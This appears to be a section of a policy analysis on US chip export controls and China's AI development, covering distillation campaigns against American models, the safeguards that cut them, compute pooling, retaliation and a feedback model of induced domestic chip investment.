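In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). By September the company had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in suspected campaigns, The Business Times reports. That month the NSA, CISA and FBI described distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). OpenAI then accused Moonshot of distillation too,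 Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Moonshot denies that its K3 model's gains came from distillation, and the accusers are its competitors and their government, so how much distillation helped remains in dispute.

Distillation does use a little of the American company's compute, because its chips produce the answers. If an exchange averages 10,000 tokens and each token takes 200 billion operations (both figures are invented), 200 million exchanges used about 4 × 10²³ operations. That total, spread over several labs, is a tenth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.2. The labs benefit mostly from the quality of the answers.

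Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would transfer the whole model at once. The thief's lag would drop to the age of the stolen model, then grow again as the American lab trained better models. But running the model would still take chips, so a thief with a tenth of the American lab's compute could run only about a tenth as many copies. Running distilled models also takes chips, though a lab can make them smaller so that they need less compute.

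The US government has tried to control models as well as chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of the weights of closed frontier models. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

American companies tightened their defences in the autumn. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that early evidence points to a fall of around 90% to 99% in the data distillers harvest. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports a fall in the same range for extraction of Claude's reasoning. The figures are Anthropic's own, and they cover only data taken from Claude, which is one of the models that Chinese labs can copy.

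The labs seem to have moved to other models. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the lab began distilling from Google and Meta. Anonymous sources also say that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes this claim as unverified. Labs can also buy logs of other people's conversations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). If Claude had supplied 40% of a lab's copied data and the safeguards stopped 95% of that, the lab would lose 38% of its copied data, or 19% if it replaced half of the loss elsewhere. So a 95% fall in copying from one company could be a fairly small setback for a lab, though the delays at Zhipu and Moonshot suggest that the safeguards have had some effect.

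Distillation also changes how much a compute restriction matters. Suppose a Chinese lab trails by 5 months in abilities it can copy and by 12 months in those it has to develop itself, and that a new restriction on compute lengthens the 12 to 18. Taking the average across all its abilities gives these lags:

| Invented example | Lag without the restriction | Lag with it | Effect of the restriction |
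|---|---|---|---|
| Lab copies half of its abilities | 8.5 months | 11.5 months | 3 months |
| Lab copies a quarter of its abilities | 10.25 months | 14.75 months | 4.5 months |

The same cut in compute delays the lab 50% longer when it can copy less. If the gap between American and Chinese models widens in 2027, forecasters will therefore struggle to separate the effects of the remote access rule and the safeguards. Attributing the whole change to the rule would overstate what it could do alone.

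### Getting more from the chips in China

A government can also respond to a shortage by concentrating chips in fewer organizations. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a national network that China launched in 2022 to pool computing power like an electrical grid, with a target of 300 exaflops by 2025. The paper estimates that the major American labs had about 30 times that much compute at the end of 2024. This comparison counts each H100 as 4 petaflops, about four times its 16-bit speed. If the Chinese target is in 16-bit operations, it equals about 300,000 H100e, and the American labs had seven times as much.

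In a model, pooling raises the share of a country's compute that goes to its leading project. If a control took away a fifth of China's compute, the state could keep its leading project the same size by raising that project's share from 40% to 50%. This response is powerful but limited, because the share can't exceed 100%, and it leaves less compute for every other Chinese lab. CSIS expects the strategy to fail in the long term, when a single training run may need millions of chips.

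Moving software to Huawei's chips has a more lasting effect. DeepSeek measured the 910C at three-quarters of its rated speed, so if better software closed that gap, every 910C would do a third more work. If all the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's April count, rated at 700,000 H100e, had the same shortfall, they would gain up to 175,000 H100e of real performance.

The November rule has made this work more urgent. Alibaba's chief executive has said the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term while China becomes less exposed to supply restrictions. Beijing has also driven some of the shift. Khan and colleagues say it made DeepSeek work with Huawei even though DeepSeek owned Nvidia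 chips and could rent newer ones.

Relocation probably helps less. A lab can move a training run to Europe, as Moonshot has tried to do, but the remote access rule applies based on where the customer is headquartered, so using a foreign data centre or opening a foreign office doesn't remove the restriction. Moving the headquarters and key staff might remove it. A model that counts compute by country would then record a loss for China even if the same researchers kept using the same chips.

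### Retaliation

China can also retaliate against US controls. Tom's Hardware reports that it has promised "countermeasures" if Washington uses the distillation allegations to contain China's AI industry. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, told The Cipher Brief that Beijing wants to use supply chains as leverage.

China's most obvious way to retaliate is to restrict exports of rare earths. It refines most of the world's supply of these metals, which chipmaking machines need for magnets and other components. In October 2025 it announced licence requirements for rare earths used in advanced chipmaking, then suspended the requirements for a year as part of a truce with the United States.

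Retaliation could directly slow the growth of American compute. If it left the United States with 10% less compute than it would otherwise have and didn't affect China's, the compute lag would shrink by just over a month, assuming compute grows threefold a year.

The greater effect may be on the control itself, which Washington could give up in negotiations. A simulation can account for this by giving the control some chance of ending each year. At 20% a year, the control has only about an even chance of lasting three years. Without that chance, the simulation treats the cut in compute supply as permanent.

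### Induced domestic investment

Critics say the controls push China to build the industry the United States wants to hold back. The Cipher Brief says the controls have greatly accelerated China's drive for self-sufficiency, and that spending on chipmaking equipment rose more than 53% in early 2025. It also cites an estimate of well over $150 billion in Chinese government support between 2014 and 2030. That support began eight years before the first chip controls, so much of the investment would have happened anyway.

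Huawei provides better evidence for the critics. It went to great trouble to keep buying TSMC dies through intermediaries, which suggests that it would have bought far less from SMIC if it had been free to choose. Instead, its orders gave SMIC practice. Goujon and colleagues cite a report that the yield on SMIC's Ascend line rose from 20% to 40% in about a year, doubling the working dies per wafer.

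Khan and colleagues argue that selling H200s would add to China's compute and do little to slow its chip industry. They reason that Chinese factories already sell everything they can make, so imports would not displace their output, and that Beijing would protect demand for domestic chips anyway. They cite a forecast that SMIC's output of Ascend dies would rise about 2.75-fold during 2026. Beijing has since refused to admit most of the licensed H200s, which supports the claim that it would protect domestic demand. The argument is weaker over several years, because plentiful imports could lower the prices and profits that pay for new factories.

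Both the critics and Khan and colleagues could be right. The controls may have persuaded Beijing that it couldn't rely on American chips, and selling some chips again would not restore its trust. In a model, a shortage would then raise domestic investment, but ending the shortage wouldn't lower investment to its old level.

Studies of firms and patents differ on the size and even the direction of the response. Most of them examine the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a US licence to receive American goods. *Technological Decoupling?* (2024), a World Bank paper, finds that sanctioned Chinese firms produced fewer and worse patents, mainly because they worked less with American inventors. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) finds that listing raised firms' patent applications and research spending.

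The two studies may conflict partly because they sample different firms. Zhang and colleagues study companies listed on mainland China's stock exchanges. Listed companies tend to be large and established, and the World Bank paper finds that firms that started with more patents suffered less. A third study, cited by CEPA, a Washington think tank, links controls on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019 to more high-quality innovation in Chinese firms.

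All of this is weak evidence about the chip controls. Zhang and colleagues' data end in 2022, the year those controls began. Patents are also a poor measure of production, and the results depend on which patents are counted. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) notes that only 1% of the inventions patented in China also appear in US filings, which many studies rely on. Investment also depends on profits, and Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) point out in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that there is little evidence on how controls affect the finances of targeted firms.

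Evidence on inputs suggests that reduced access to foreign technology and equipment slows China's response. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields, relative to other fields. KIEP's *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, a South Korean study, finds that China's imports of chipmaking equipment fell by 32.5% after October 2022. Part of the drop was in regions where Samsung and SK Hynix have factories, so the figure overstates the loss to Chinese firms. Still, investment in new factories achieves less when firms can't buy the best equipment.

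Critics also worry that lost sales weaken American chipmakers. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined 30 American and allied firms and found no substantial evidence of this so far.

Companies can respond before a control starts. According to Goujon and colleagues, the press reported the planned restrictions on high-bandwidth memory six months ahead, which gave Huawei time to build its stockpile. A model should therefore raise imports in the period before an expected ban, or it will overstate the compute that the ban removes.

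### A feedback term

The last step is to let a shortage of compute raise later domestic output. Two equations are enough:

Extra domestic output next year = extra domestic output this year + f × shortfall at the end of this year

Shortfall = last year's shortfall + blocked imports − extra domestic output

The shortfall is the difference between China's stock without the control and its stock with it. The number f sets how strongly China responds to the shortfall. If f is 20%, a shortfall of 1 million H100e leads China to build factories that make an extra 200,000 H100e every year from then on. If the shortfall disappears, China stops adding factories but keeps the ones it has.

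In this invented example, the control blocks 1 million H100e of imports each year and chips never wear out.

| Shortfall in million H100e at the end of | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 7 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| f = 5% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| f = 20% | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| f = 20%, extra output limited to 0.5 million a year | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.8 |

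In the third row, extra domestic output replaces all the blocked imports by year 4. The shortfall from earlier years remains, so China keeps building, and by year 7 the extra output is twice the blocked imports. From then on China has more compute than it would have had without the control, and by year 10 it is 3 million H100e ahead.

The reversal happens because the factories keep running after the shortage that led to them ends. If extra output were 20% of the current shortfall, it would fall as the shortfall shrank. The shortfall would then level off at 5 million H100e and never turn negative.

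Controls on equipment and memory can also prevent the reversal, as the last row shows. If they hold China's extra chip output below the volume of blocked imports, the shortfall keeps growing however much Beijing wants to invest. Whether a control on chips works or backfires could therefore depend on whether China can buy the machines to make its own.

The growth rate of the blocked imports matters just as much. If they grow 50% a year, the same 20% response leaves China 52 million H100e short in year 10, compared with 113 million without a response. World chip output is growing faster than 50% a year, which makes a reversal this decade unlikely. A reversal becomes more plausible in the 2030s if growth slows and China gets better tools.

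The American Action Forum draws a similar lesson from the Cold War, when Western controls delayed the Soviet bloc's access to technology but didn't prevent it. Even in the third row, China spends six years with less compute than it would otherwise have had. If year 1 is 2026, a forecast that stops in 2030 shows a shortfall in every row, and only a forecast that runs past 2031 shows the reversal.
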